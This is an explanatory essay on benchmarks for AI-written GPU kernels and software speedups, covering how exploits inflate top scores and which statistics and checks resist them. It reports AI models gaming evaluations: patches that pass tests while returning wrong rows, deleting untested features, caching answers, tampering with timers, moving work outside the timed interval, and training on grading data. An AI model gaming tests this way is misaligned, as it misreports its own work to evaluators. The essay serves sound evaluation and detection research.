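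Examined cases are a poor guide to how many high scores are false, because they aren't chosen at random. Suppose a leaderboard has 20 entries above 10×, and someone reads the five most suspicious and finds four exploits. That is 80% of the entries examined, but the share of all 20 could be anywhere from 20%, if the other 15 are honest, to 95%, if they are all exploits. People are also less likely to write about entries they checked and found honest, because those make dull reading.

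The same habit exaggerates the link between high scores and exploits. If people mainly investigate scores above 50×, they will mainly find exploits above 50×, even if just as many go unnoticed at 2×. The grouped multiplication entry shows that exploits around 2× exist. Some automated systems have a similar limitation. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes one that runs its robustness check only on kernels that become the best of their run. The check doesn't depend on anyone's suspicions, but it can't find exploits in the other kernels.

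A huge ratio isn't proof of an exploit either. In another GPU MODE contest, on QR factorisation (which splits a matrix into two simpler ones), an entrant used OpenAI's Codex to write a kernel 232 times as fast as the baseline. In *Auto-research with codex*, sankalp reports that it came 12th out of 183, so eleven entries were faster still. A very slow baseline is a simpler explanation than all eleven being exploits.

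The examined cases show that a false score can pass a careful harness and reach first place. Showing that exploits are more common at the top than elsewhere would require examining every entry above a certain score and a random sample of those below it, then comparing the two rates. *KernelBench-Verified* comes closest, because it ran hidden tests on every kernel regardless of score. But it reports failures by model, level and type of input, not by the rejected kernels' apparent speed.

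## When does selecting the top results not favour exploits?

In *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for ordinary software, exploits became rarer as the required speedup rose, the opposite of what the argument from tails seems to predict. Its 102 tasks come from the histories of ten open-source projects, including NumPy (numerical computing) and Pandas (data analysis). Each task is based on a change that a human expert made to speed up the code. An AI agent gets the code from before that change, plus a script that uses the slow function, and has to make the code faster.

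The agent's patch (its changes to the code) succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. Some of the tests are hidden from the agent. The experts' median speedup was 2.43×, so a typical task requires a speedup of about 2.3×. Epoch AI's *GSO* page reprints the prompt, which tells the agent to preserve the code's behaviour and not to "overoptimize" for the inputs in the script.

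Shetty and Jain (2025) found that exploits became less common as the required speedup rose. Their system, HackDetector, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short list of criteria, asks several times whether the agent's patch is an exploit, and takes the majority answer. On average, it flagged 30% of a model's attempts as exploits, and 18% of attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests. At the 95% speedup threshold, the rate was between 1% and 5%. Shetty and Jain concluded that most exploits rely on crude tricks that don't meet a strict speed requirement.

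These verdicts cover more than the exploits described so far. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a patch that had to check whether a list of row numbers was consecutive. The patch checks only three of the numbers, so it returns the wrong rows for a list such as 0, 1, 2, 7, 4. A Gemini model sped up a data-validation library by deleting a feature that the tests didn't cover. Both patches still do part of the work, so they may gain much less speed than a kernel that does nothing. The developers tuned the detector by checking hundreds of the patches it had flagged, which reveals false alarms but not how many exploits it missed.

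### Are there really fewer exploits above the threshold?

HackDetector's rate is the number of exploits divided by the number of all attempts. A higher threshold removes patches of every kind, so this rate can only fall. The mixture argument is about the share of exploits among the patches that remain, which can grow even as HackDetector's rate falls.

The same number of exploits makes up a larger share of successes when fewer patches clear the threshold. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page lists a pass rate of 12.5% for OpenAI's o3 and 44% for the much newer Claude Opus 4.7. If exploits that clear the threshold make up 5% of all attempts, they could be 40% of o3's successes but only 11% of Opus 4.7's.

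In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) published scores with and without exploits, so we can calculate the share due to exploits. PerfAgent has a model improve its patch over up to five rounds. After each round, it gives the model the test results and shows where the program spends its time. They tested it on GSO and on 100 tasks from a similar benchmark, SWE-fficiency, using the 95% threshold for both. Their detector combines GSO's judge with a check for code that behaves differently when it is being timed.

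| Benchmark | Model and method | Patches above threshold | Exploits among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | GPT-5.1, one attempt | 21 | 1 | 5% |
| GSO | GPT-5.1, best of five | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| GSO | GPT-5.1, PerfAgent | 45 | 5 | 11% |
| GSO | Kimi-K2, one attempt | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| GSO | Kimi-K2, PerfAgent | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| SWE-fficiency | GPT-5.1, one attempt | 27 | 1 | 4% |
| SWE-fficiency | GPT-5.1, best of five | 71 | 3 | 4% |
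| SWE-fficiency | GPT-5.1, PerfAgent | 75 | 1 | 1% |
| SWE-fficiency | Kimi-K2, one attempt | 26 | 4 | 15% |
| SWE-fficiency | Kimi-K2, PerfAgent | 46 | 14 | 30% |

GPT-5.1's successes on GSO are nearly all genuine, but most of Kimi-K2's single-attempt successes are exploits. GPT-5.1 passed the correctness tests on 90 tasks and Kimi-K2 on 66. If both models produced test-passing exploits at the average rate of 18%, exploits would make up about 20% of GPT-5.1's correct patches and 28% of Kimi-K2's. Requiring 95% of the expert's speedup would then have lowered the share of exploits to 5% for GPT-5.1 and raised it to 60% for Kimi-K2. This is only suggestive, because either model's rate may differ from the average and the counts are small. But it fits the mixture formula, in which the share of exploits depends on how many genuine results reach the top. GPT-5.1 had 20 genuine successes, while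 Kimi-K2 had only four.

The best-of-five rows are better evidence against the argument. Deng and colleagues used the hidden tests to pick the best of five attempts, and the share of exploits didn't rise on either benchmark. But five attempts is a very short search.

### Why might exploits gain so little?

One explanation is that GSO's scoring limits what an exploit can gain. Each task has several speed tests, and GSO combines their speedups with a harmonic mean, which is the number of tests divided by the sum of 1 ÷ speedup across the tests. Shetty and colleagues give the example of a patch that scores 0.1× on one test and 1,000× on another. Its geometric mean is 10×, but its harmonic mean is 0.2×.

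Suppose the expert made every test 2.43 times as fast. An exploit reduces the running time to zero on a fraction f of the tests and leaves the others as slow as they were. Its speedup relative to the expert's code is then

1 ÷ (2.43 × (1 − f)).

This reaches 0.95 only when f is at least 57%. An exploit that works on only half of the tests will fail no matter how fast it makes them, so one that depends on the inputs in the visible script is unlikely to pass.

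Some exploits also have a built-in limit on how much they can raise a score. Lowering numerical precision is one, and it was the most common exploit among the kernel submissions that Lin and colleagues rejected (259 of 589). If most exploits were like this, more of them would appear in the middle of a ranking than at the top. But another 301 of the rejected submissions tampered with the timer, hid work from it or replayed stored answers, and those scores have no such limit.

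Another explanation is the pass-or-fail threshold. A patch that makes the code 100 times as fast counts the same as one that just matches the expert, so a bigger exploit earns no extra reward. That could matter a great deal in a search that uses passing as its reward. But it can't explain how the agents behaved on GSO, because their prompt contained only an instruction to make the script faster, with no mention of the threshold. GSO's main score also allows only one attempt per task, so there is no selection among finished patches.

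A threshold doesn't keep exploits out if the timer is faulty. SWE-fficiency's script runs the same workload many times, so a patch can store the first answer and reuse it. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 these timings as its only feedback between rounds, and 62 of its 100 patches cleared the threshold. Their detector flagged 18 of the 62 (29%) as exploits, 14 of which stored results or kept other information between runs. When the researchers repeated the experiment but timed only the first run, 49 patches cleared the same threshold, and 3 of them were exploits. The number of genuine successes hardly changed, from 44 to 46.

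Continuous scoring doesn't always reward extreme results either. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) scores each correct patch by its speedup relative to the expert's, then takes the harmonic mean over all tasks. If an agent matches the expert on 99 of 100 tasks and reduces the running time of the last to zero, its overall score rises only from 1 to 1.01, so one enormous exploit gains it almost nothing. If it instead breaks the last task, and the expert's speedup there was 100×, its score falls to 0.50. Deng and colleagues used GSO's threshold for both benchmarks partly because a few such failures can dominate the score.

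To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know each patch's measured speedup and whether the detector flagged it. We could then calculate the share of patches above each threshold that are exploits, including at two, five or ten times the expert's speedup, which GSO's published results don't cover. If exploits gain little, their share should keep falling as the threshold rises. If the rate fell only because it counts all attempts, the share could stay flat or rise. Testing the effect of the pass mark would take an experiment with two searches on the same tasks, one rewarded for passing and the other for speed.

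### How large can genuine speedups be?

Exploits are also less likely to dominate the top results when some genuine speedups are very large. After DeepReinforce repaired CUDA-L1's timer, its second-highest score was 64.4×, on the diagonal-matrix task. Li and colleagues show that the new version of the code skips the matrix's zeros in a single line of PyTorch.

A rough calculation shows that the hardware allows a 64× speedup. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the full multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, or 7 milliseconds at the A100 GPU's peak speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The short version mostly reads and writes 134 megabytes, which takes 70 to 90 microseconds, so the maximum speedup is roughly 80× to 100×. The rest of CUDA-L1's top ten is less impressive. The first-place kernel, at 120×, and the third-place kernel, at 31×, both come from tasks whose answer is always zero.

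Better algorithms can produce even larger gains. On one GSO task, OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote the code that opens image files so that it read only the essential information instead of decompressing every frame. The work now grows in proportion to the input size rather than with its square. The human expert had only added a simple check. Doubling the input roughly doubles a speedup like this, so it has no fixed ceiling. Both better algorithms and some exploits can produce speedups that grow with the input, so that growth isn't proof of an exploit.

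Fusing steps that spend most of their time moving data is a more common source of large gains, as with the 8.5× GELU kernel. AI agents can now do this kind of work well enough to win competitions. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a first, a second and a third place in a contest with 245 submissions. Agents running Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 wrote all the code, and in the first- and third-place entries they also chose the strategy. The organisers judged both correctness and speed, so these results don't depend on the team's own measurements.

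*Agentic Kernel Optimization* describes another team's kernels for the same contest and compares them with FlashInfer, an established library of kernels for running language models. The last column is the ratio of the first two.

| Kernel | FlashInfer over PyTorch | Agents over PyTorch | Agents over FlashInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layer | 47× | 93× | 2.0× |
| Sparse attention | 10× | 181× | 18× |
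| Top-k indexer | 52× | 1,101× | 21× |

The PyTorch versions are very slow, which accounts for a large part of each headline figure. In the contest's official evaluation, the 93× kernel was 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer, slightly ahead of the entry that won the track for agents with human guidance, at 1.68 times.

The 1,101× speedup also has a simple explanation. The top-k indexer scores the earlier tokens (pieces of text) in a sequence and returns the 2,048 with the highest scores. If a sequence has no more than 2,048 tokens, it must return them all, so scoring is unnecessary. PyTorch scores them anyway, while the kernel skips this step. In 69 of the 128 test cases, every sequence was that short, and speedups ranged from 477× to 5,366×. The shortcut is correct for any sequence that short, so it isn't an exploit, but the average depends heavily on how many short sequences the test includes.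 In the other 59 cases, the kernel was still 107 to 756 times as fast as PyTorch. These are the team's own measurements.

Early versions of the mixture-of-experts kernel also scored above 1,000×, but they did so by returning stored answers. So a 1,000× speedup can be an exploit on one task and genuine on another, even when the same agents wrote both kernels.

A slow baseline can help genuine kernels outrank exploits only when the ranking combines different tasks. If the baseline for a task takes ten times as long, every speedup on that task is ten times as large, including the exploits', so their order stays the same. But a genuine kernel with a very slow baseline can outscore an exploit on another task whose baseline was already fast. This gives genuine speedups a long tail of their own, and in the earlier worked example, a wide enough spread of genuine speedups kept exploits to about 12%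 at any threshold.

### Why look for the maximum at all?

Someone who runs a language model needs only one good kernel for each operation. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes AI-written kernels from generation through benchmarking to deployment. A thousand slow candidates use computing time but do no harm once someone has deployed the fast one, because the user needs only the best candidate that really works.

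Keeping a model's best attempt instead of its last can greatly improve the reported results. *daVinci-kernel* (2026) has a model revise its kernels over several turns. On KernelBench Level 1, the final attempt reached a speedup of at least 1.2× on 32.5% of tasks, while the best attempt did so on 56.1%. Some of that difference may come from lucky timing measurements near the cutoff.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, go further and design the whole search around the single best result. They take OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and keep training it on one problem for 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step, at a cost of about $500. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward. This method gives each attempt a weight proportional to

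exp(β × reward),

where a higher β puts more weight on the best attempts. With β = 1, an attempt with a reward of 3 counts about 7 times as much as one with a reward of 1. With β = 5, it counts about 22,000 times as much. The system adjusts β automatically to limit how far each step can change the model. When it chooses an earlier kernel to build on, it also looks at the best result that kernel has led to, not the average.

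If the argument about exploits always held, this search should produce many of them. The researchers tested the search on TriMul, a past GPU MODE contest based on an operation from the protein-folding program AlphaFold. Times are in microseconds.

| GPU | Best human entry | Best of 25,600 separate attempts | Trained search | Gain over best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,532 | 9,220 | 2,198 | 2.06× |
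| H100 | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 | 1.18× |
| B200 | 1,039 | 3,255 | 914 | 1.14× |
| MI300X | 2,516 | 4,902 | 1,556 | 1.62× |

(The paper puts the gain above 15% on every GPU, but on the B200 it is about 14%.)

The A100 and H100 times come from the official leaderboard. For the other two GPUs, the researchers ran ten trials on the same infrastructure as the contest, and the organisers verified them. Three organisers also reviewed the solution. They found that it combined steps to reduce memory traffic, much as the best human entries did but more thoroughly, and used NVIDIA's standard library for the large multiplication. This review matters because GPU MODE's harness has accepted exploits in other contests.

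The organisers' one reservation was that the solution stores intermediate results in 16-bit numbers. The contest allowed this, but it could cause numerical problems in a full workload. Lin and colleagues would count a similar reduction in precision as an exploit where the task requires 32-bit arithmetic, so whether a speedup is genuine depends partly on the rules.

The method doesn't always find something better. In a second contest, for part of DeepSeek's attention mechanism, its best kernels were no faster than the top human entry. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that one to five steps of such training on KernelBench tasks did worse than random sampling. This doesn't conflict with the 50-step result, since it involved far fewer steps.

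### When does the argument hold?

Selecting the top results favours exploits only if the search can find them. Deng and colleagues' repair to the timer removed most of the exploits and left the genuine successes. Even if a harness still has flaws, a particular model may never find them, especially in a short search, and the highest score may well be genuine.

Selecting the top results favours exploits only if they also produce larger speedups than genuine improvements do. This is likely when a kernel can skip nearly all the work and the baseline is already fast. It is less likely when the exploit only lowers precision, when it has to work on many different tests, or when the ranking includes tasks with very slow baselines.

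Finally, selection favours exploits only if they are still present when someone picks the winner. A check must be very thorough to remove enough of them first. In the earlier worked example, 718 exploits and 540 genuine kernels scored above 5×. If a check removes 99% of exploits at every score but no genuine kernels, only about 7 exploits remain above 5×, or 1% of the total. But above 10× there were 500 exploits and 4 genuine kernels, so the same check leaves 5 exploits and 4 genuine kernels, and the top score is still more likely than not to come from an exploit.

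## Should reports give the maximum, the mean or the median?

A top score can be false even after a thorough check, so readers learn very little from a report that gives only the maximum. An average is safer, but a few false scores change some kinds of average far more than others.

Suppose a system writes kernels for 100 tasks, and 97 of the kernels match the baseline at 1×. The other three score 71×, 34× and 235×, which were GPT-5.5's scores on the three KernelBench tasks whose answer is always zero.

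| Number reported | What it describes | All at 1× | With three high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | The single best score | 1× | 235× |
| Arithmetic mean | The sum of the speedups divided by the number of tasks | 1× | 4.37× |
| Geometric mean | The typical factor, with 2× and 0.5× cancelling out | 1× | 1.14× |
| Harmonic mean | The gain in total time, if every baseline takes equally long | 1× | 1.03× |
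| Median | The speedup that half of the tasks reach | 1× | 1× |
| 90th percentile | The speedup that the top tenth of tasks reach | 1× | 1× |
| Share of tasks above 1× | How often the new kernel is faster | 0% | 3% |

The three high scores add 337 to the sum of the speedups, so the arithmetic mean rises by 3.37. The geometric mean averages logarithms, and the logarithms of the three scores add up to 13.2, or 0.13 per task, so the geometric mean rises by 14%. The median doesn't change because the other 97 scores are all equal. If they differed, it could move by at most three places in the ranking.

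The last row is KernelBench's fast_p with p = 1, where a false score adds only one task. That one task matters more at a high threshold. In this example fast_10 is also 3%, and none of that comes from faster code. Papers define fast_p slightly differently. KernelBench counts only kernels above the threshold, while *AKG kernel Agent* (2025), which describes a system that writes kernels for several kinds of processor, also counts kernels exactly at it.

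*KernelBench-Verified* left the three tasks out of its averages because they would otherwise "dominate the geometric mean". "Dominate" slightly overstates their effect. Including them would raise GPT-5.5's Level 2 average from 0.85× to about 0.98×, and the share of tasks on which it beats PyTorch from 65% to 66%. Still, a reader would take 0.98× as a near tie with PyTorch and 0.85× as a clear loss.

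### Which mean?

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that the arithmetic mean of normalised results, such as speedups, leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written kernels on several hardware platforms, illustrates the problem with two speedups, 0.5× and 2×. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25×, which looks like a gain. But if the baseline and the submission swap roles, the speedups become 2× and 0.5×, and the mean is still 1.25×. By this measure, each program is 25% faster than the other. The geometric mean is 1× in both cases.

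Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it doesn't track the time a computer takes. In his example, one computer runs two programs in 1 second and 1,000 seconds, and another runs them in 10 and 100. The geometric mean rates the two computers as equal, although the first takes 1,001 seconds in total and the other takes 110. Smith would add up each computer's times before comparing them.

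The same thing can happen with kernels. Suppose one task takes 10 milliseconds and doesn't improve, while another drops from 0.1 milliseconds to 0.001. The speedups are 1× and 100×, so their geometric mean is 10×, but the total time falls only from 10.1 to 10.001 milliseconds, a gain of 1%. An exploit on a short task therefore has little effect on a comparison of total times. Hoefler and Belli (2015), in *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems*, mostly agree with Smith. They advise researchers to summarise the times themselves and to use the geometric mean of the ratios only when the times aren't available.

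Smith's argument assumes a set of programs that represents a real workload, and KernelBench isn't one. When the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab resized the tasks for version 0.1, the ReLU task's running time went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. In a comparison of total times, that change alone would have given ReLU about 530 times as much weight. The geometric mean gives every task the same weight, which is also arbitrary, but the weights don't depend on the input sizes. It seems a reasonable summary for a collection of unrelated tasks, while total time is better for a real workload.

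*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* attempts the second kind of figure. It measures how much of a program's running time goes on operations that AI-written kernels could plausibly take over. In seven workloads, that share ranged from 8.9% to 58.2%. The highest figure came from recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people. On 12 recommender tasks, the kernels beat the baseline 41.7% of the time, with a median speedup of 1.552×, and the paper projects a saving of 8.63% for the whole program. That is exactly what this formula gives:

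58.2% × 41.7% × (1 − 1/1.552) = 8.63%.

The projection assumes that the wins are spread evenly over the running time. But the paper finds that a single embedding kernel takes up most of this time, so the true saving depends mainly on whether the AI can speed up that kernel. For transformers, the networks behind language models, the paper estimates a realistic gain of roughly 1%, because highly tuned libraries already do 80% to 86% of the work.

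### How many exploits can a median tolerate?

The median resists exploits as long as they are fairly rare. Let ε be the share of the reported scores that are exploits, and assume the worst case, in which every exploit scores above the reported median. Half of all scores lie below the median, and all of those are genuine. Genuine scores make up 1 − ε of the total, so the share of genuine scores below the reported median is

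0.5 / (1 − ε).

Suppose every exploit scores higher than every genuine result. If 1% of the scores are exploits, the reported median is at the 50.5th percentile of the genuine scores, which is almost the true median. If a third are exploits, it is at about the 75th percentile.

The next table applies this to the invented distributions from the earlier worked example, where genuine speedups have a median of 1.4× and exploits a median of 10×.

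| Share of exploits | Percentile of genuine scores | Reported median | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50th | 1.40× | 1.40× | 1.59× |
| 1% | 50.5th | 1.41× | 1.43× | 1.78× |
| 10% | 56th | 1.50× | 1.70× | 3.48× |
| 33% | 75th | 1.95× | 2.68× | 7.84× |
| 45% | 91st | 2.73× | 3.39× | 10.1× |

Above 50%, the reported median is itself the score of an exploit, and it offers no protection at all.

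The same rule applies to other percentiles. The reported q-quantile is the q/(1 − ε) quantile of the genuine scores, but once ε exceeds 1 − q, it is an exploit's score. The 90th percentile is therefore genuine only if fewer than 10% of the scores are exploits, and the 75th only if fewer than 25% are. The CUDA-L1 results fit this rule. A third of the implementations used the timing flaw, and repairing it cut the 75th percentile by a factor of 3.1 but the median by only 1.3.

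The relevant share is the share among the reported scores, which can be much higher than the share among all the kernels the search produced. In the worked example 1% of candidates are exploits. If the search tries 100 candidates per task and keeps the best, an exploit wins on about half of the tasks, and the median over tasks is then worthless. (This assumes that the harness is equally easy to fool on every task. If only a few tasks have a flaw, the exploits stay confined to those and the median survives.)

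The same median can mean different things after five attempts and after 500. *KernelGenBench* lists how many exploits its filters caught with one attempt per task and with five. The count rose from 3 to 8 for GPT-5.4 and from 3 to 7 for Claude Opus 4.6, but fell from 3 to 2 for Claude Opus 4.5. These counts are too small to give a rate, but they are a reason for reports to publish the number of attempts.

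### What does a median leave out?

A few extreme scores barely change a median, whether they are false or real. If the 71×, 34× and 235× in the first example had been genuine, the median would still have been 1×. Someone who spends most of their computing budget on one of those three operations could not have learned from the median about the result that mattered most to them.

The median also doesn't measure the speedup of the best kernel available for deployment. The maximum is the right number for someone who needs only that kernel, provided the speedup is real.

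Slow kernels lower the median even though a user can discard them and keep running PyTorch. *KernelBenchX* (2026) pooled all the correct kernels in its tests and found a median speedup of 1.0008×, with 46.6% of the kernels slower than PyTorch. A user who tests each kernel and keeps only the faster ones would still get a speedup from roughly half of them. A more useful figure for this user is the geometric mean speedup, with every slow or incorrect kernel counted as 1×. The chosen kernels need to be timed again, because some of those just above 1× will have measured faster only by chance.

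The median also depends on which results are included. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* reports a median of 1.235× for the best model on KernelBench Level 1, but only over the 22 of 56 problems with a verified speedup. If the other 34 count as 1×, the median is 1×. Both figures are correct, but 1.235× is the gain to expect only when there is one, and the median of 1× shows that on most problems there isn't.

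A kernel's speedup also depends on the GPU. In *KernelBenchX*, 18% of correct kernels were slower than PyTorch on an A100, compared with 76% on an L20. A kernel's best speedup on any GPU was typically 2.15 times its worst, and in one case 21.4 times. A report that gives each kernel's speedup on its best GPU would therefore overstate the results even if every timing were exact.

### How a stricter test can raise the average

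Removing bad kernels can also distort an average. In *KernelBench-Verified*, the stricter error tolerance raised the Level 1 average for six of the seven models, including GPT-5.5.

| Model | Tasks solved, looser limit | Speedup | Tasks solved, stricter limit | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 0.90× | 83% | 1.25× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.85× | 83% | 0.85× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 0.46× | 71% | 0.85× |
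| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 0.32× | 72% | 0.64× |

The averages cover only the tasks a model solved, and the stricter limit removed 16 of GPT-5.5's 99. We can work out roughly how slow those were. For the average over 99 tasks to be 0.90× and the average over the remaining 83 to be 1.25×, the 16 missing tasks must have averaged about 0.16×, or six times slower than PyTorch. (This assumes that the stricter limit didn't change which kernel won on the other tasks.)

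The change in tolerance also moves Claude Opus 4.7 from fifth of the seven models to a tie for second. Someone advertising a model could therefore improve its average by choosing a stricter test, and the choice would look like extra rigour.

The share of all tasks with a correct solution that is faster than the baseline doesn't have this problem. Failed tasks stay in the denominator, so a stricter test can't raise the share. A report that averages over solved tasks should give the success rate next to the average, and a comparison of two models or two tests should use only the tasks common to both sets of results.

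### What do developers report?

AMD's recent benchmark shows how much the choice of number can matter. Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernelArena*, compared six combinations of coding agent and language model on AMD's MI300X GPU. One of them was GEAKv3, AMD's own agent for optimising kernels. Its announcement leads with average speedups, and GEAKv3 has the highest average in every category. The tables further down also include medians and percentiles. These are four of the results for 20 kernels written in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA:

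| Agent and model | Mean | Median | 25th percentile | 90th percentile | Tasks above 1× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEAKv3, Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.04× | 3.03× | 1.24× | 38.81× | 95% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.08× | 3.05× | 1.38× | 18.53× | 95% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.27× | 2.85× | 1.04× | 17.99× | 95% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.03× | 1.99× | 1.21× | 20.57× | 100% |

GEAKv3 is almost 50% ahead of Claude Code on the mean and level with it on the median. Its whole lead comes from the top few tasks. If those speedups are genuine, GEAKv3 is better at finding large gains, which the median doesn't reflect. But the lead may not exist if one or two of them are exploits. The announcement doesn't describe what the fastest kernels did, so readers can't tell whether the speedups are genuine.

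On a second set of 20 kernels, written in the Triton language, GEAKv3 also leads on the median (1.31× against 1.05× for the next best), which is better evidence of a real advantage. The runner-up on the mean, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, averages 1.96×, but its median is 1.05× and its 90th percentile only 1.31×. The scores imply that this average covers the 19 tasks it solved. Its two best kernels must then have speedups totalling about 18, so at least one reached around 9× or more. Without those two, the average would be at most about 1.13×. Younesian and colleagues point out that most of the gain here comes from a few kernels.

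Their scoring system gives the largest speedups even more weight. A kernel earns 20 points for compiling, 100 for being correct, and 100 times its speedup, with no upper limit. The weakest configuration, Cursor with a model called Composer 2, averaged 254 points on the HIP tasks. If one of its 20 kernels had scored a 100× speedup instead of 1×, its average would have risen by 495 points to 749, enough for second place. The announcement's risk section covers incorrect, unsafe and numerically faulty kernels, but not exploits.

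*AKG kernel Agent* uses the geometric mean and breaks it down by type of task, which is a good way to expose a weak baseline. Its kernels for CPUs averaged 9× PyTorch's speed on one group of tasks but were slower than PyTorch on matrix multiplication and convolution. The paper attributes such large gains to PyTorch building some operations out of many small steps.

Companies that build the leading models also publish speedups, usually in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Several of Anthropic's cards, such as those for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, include a kernel-writing test. Anthropic reports the best speedup and compares it with what a human expert could do in a given time. Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview equates a 300× speedup with 40 hours of work. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page of outside notes on Anthropic's models, lists the results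 as 399× for Mythos Preview and 190× for Opus 4.6. Because only the best speedup counts, a single kernel can move a model past the 40-hour mark, although Anthropic says it didn't use these tests for its formal decision about the model's risks.

The Mythos Preview card discloses more about exploits than AMD's announcement does. Anthropic screened every run for cheating and found two kinds it hadn't seen before in these tests. On a task to speed up language model training, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the timed interval. On another task, which had nothing to do with speed, it trained a forecasting model on the data meant for grading that model. Anthropic excluded runs with such problems, and people reviewed every top-scoring run. A best speedup is much more credible after that kind of review.

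Excluding runs can still bias an average, for the same reason that the stricter tolerance can. Suppose a model achieves a genuine 50× speedup in six of ten runs and exploits the evaluation in the other four because it can't find a real improvement. The average over the six valid runs is 50×, but it falls to about 30× if the other four count as 1×. Readers therefore need the number of excluded runs as well as the average of the rest.

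According to the same card, after Mythos Preview had finished optimising a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky timing. Its notes gave the stable median as about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded 7.473 as a new best. That is only 1.4% faster, or about two standard deviations from the median. The best of 160 normally distributed timings should be about 2.7 standard deviations better than average, so luck could easily explain the improvement.

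For repeated runs of the same code, the median is the better choice because the runs differ only by noise. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, which runs long-established processor benchmarks, takes the median over repeated runs of each program and then the geometric mean over programs, according to *Benchmarking*, a set of lecture notes from UMass Amherst.

### A minimum report

A report should start with the distribution, because any single number leaves out information. Ideally, it lists the speedup and both running times for every task, so that readers can calculate whichever average they prefer. If that takes too much room, it can give five percentiles and the share of tasks above 1×, counting failed tasks in the denominator.

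The report should then explain how the search chose the kernels by giving the number of candidates per task, including those from abandoned runs, and the rule for picking a winner, such as the fastest of five that pass the correctness check. It should also say whether the system saw its scores during the search, because a search with feedback can build on its own exploits. For the baseline, the report should give the PyTorch version, the settings and the GPU, because one setting can change PyTorch's speed by up to eight times.

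Such a report can be short, as GPT-5.5's Level 2 result in *KernelBench-Verified* shows. GPT-5.5 wrote five kernels per task without seeing any scores, and the fastest correct one was compared with PyTorch using TF32 on an H200. It solved 96 of 97 tasks and beat PyTorch on 63 of them. The geometric mean speedup over the solved tasks was 0.85×.

The maximum belongs in the report only with the details of its verification: which task it came from, how long the baseline and the kernel took, who read the code, and which tests the kernel passed beyond those used in the search. One kernel in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* scored 283×, but it wrote only 0.3% of its output. The paper's abstract presents that score as an exploit and gives the verified median of 1.235× as the result.

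## How can a top result be checked before it is believed?

The quickest check on a high score is to compare the kernel's running time with the hardware limit, the shortest time the GPU could take to do the required arithmetic and move the data. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on NVIDIA's H100.

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion, because each entry of the result needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.139 milliseconds. The GPU also has to read both matrices and write the result, about 100 megabytes in total, which takes at least 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. It can compute and move data at the same time,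 so the hardware limit is the longer time, 0.139 milliseconds. If PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds (an invented figure), no genuine kernel can be more than about 1.4 times as fast.

This limit is generous because it assumes that every arithmetic unit is always busy and that the kernel starts instantly. The lab therefore recommends looking more closely even at kernels that only just reach it.

The limit also depends on the number format. With TF32, the H100 runs at half its 16-bit speed, so the same multiplication takes at least 0.28 milliseconds. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* flags a kernel only if it runs more than 10% faster than the 16-bit limit, to avoid flagging kernels that legitimately use 16-bit arithmetic. A TF32 kernel could therefore be reported as running this multiplication at twice the possible speed without being flagged.

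Lin and colleagues built SOL-ExecBench, their March 2026 benchmark, around the hardware limit. It has 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models. A program called SOLAR traces the PyTorch version of each task, counts the arithmetic and the necessary data movement, and calculates the limit for NVIDIA's B200. The score is then

SOL score = (baseline time − limit) ÷ [(kernel time − limit) + (baseline time − limit)].

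If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 100 microseconds scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that takes 50 scores 1. The kernel at 75 has closed half the gap between the baseline and the limit, so the score only approximates the share of the gap closed. In Lin and colleagues' data, the score correlates with that share at 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary speedup.

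The scoring formula doesn't enforce the ceiling of 1 by itself, so a kernel with an absurd running time of 1 microsecond would score 50. Lin and colleagues treat any time below the limit as a reason for an audit. Even with the ceiling, an exploit slightly slower than the limit would score almost 1 and beat nearly every legitimate kernel. The ceiling therefore does much more to keep exploits from distorting the average than to keep them out of first place.

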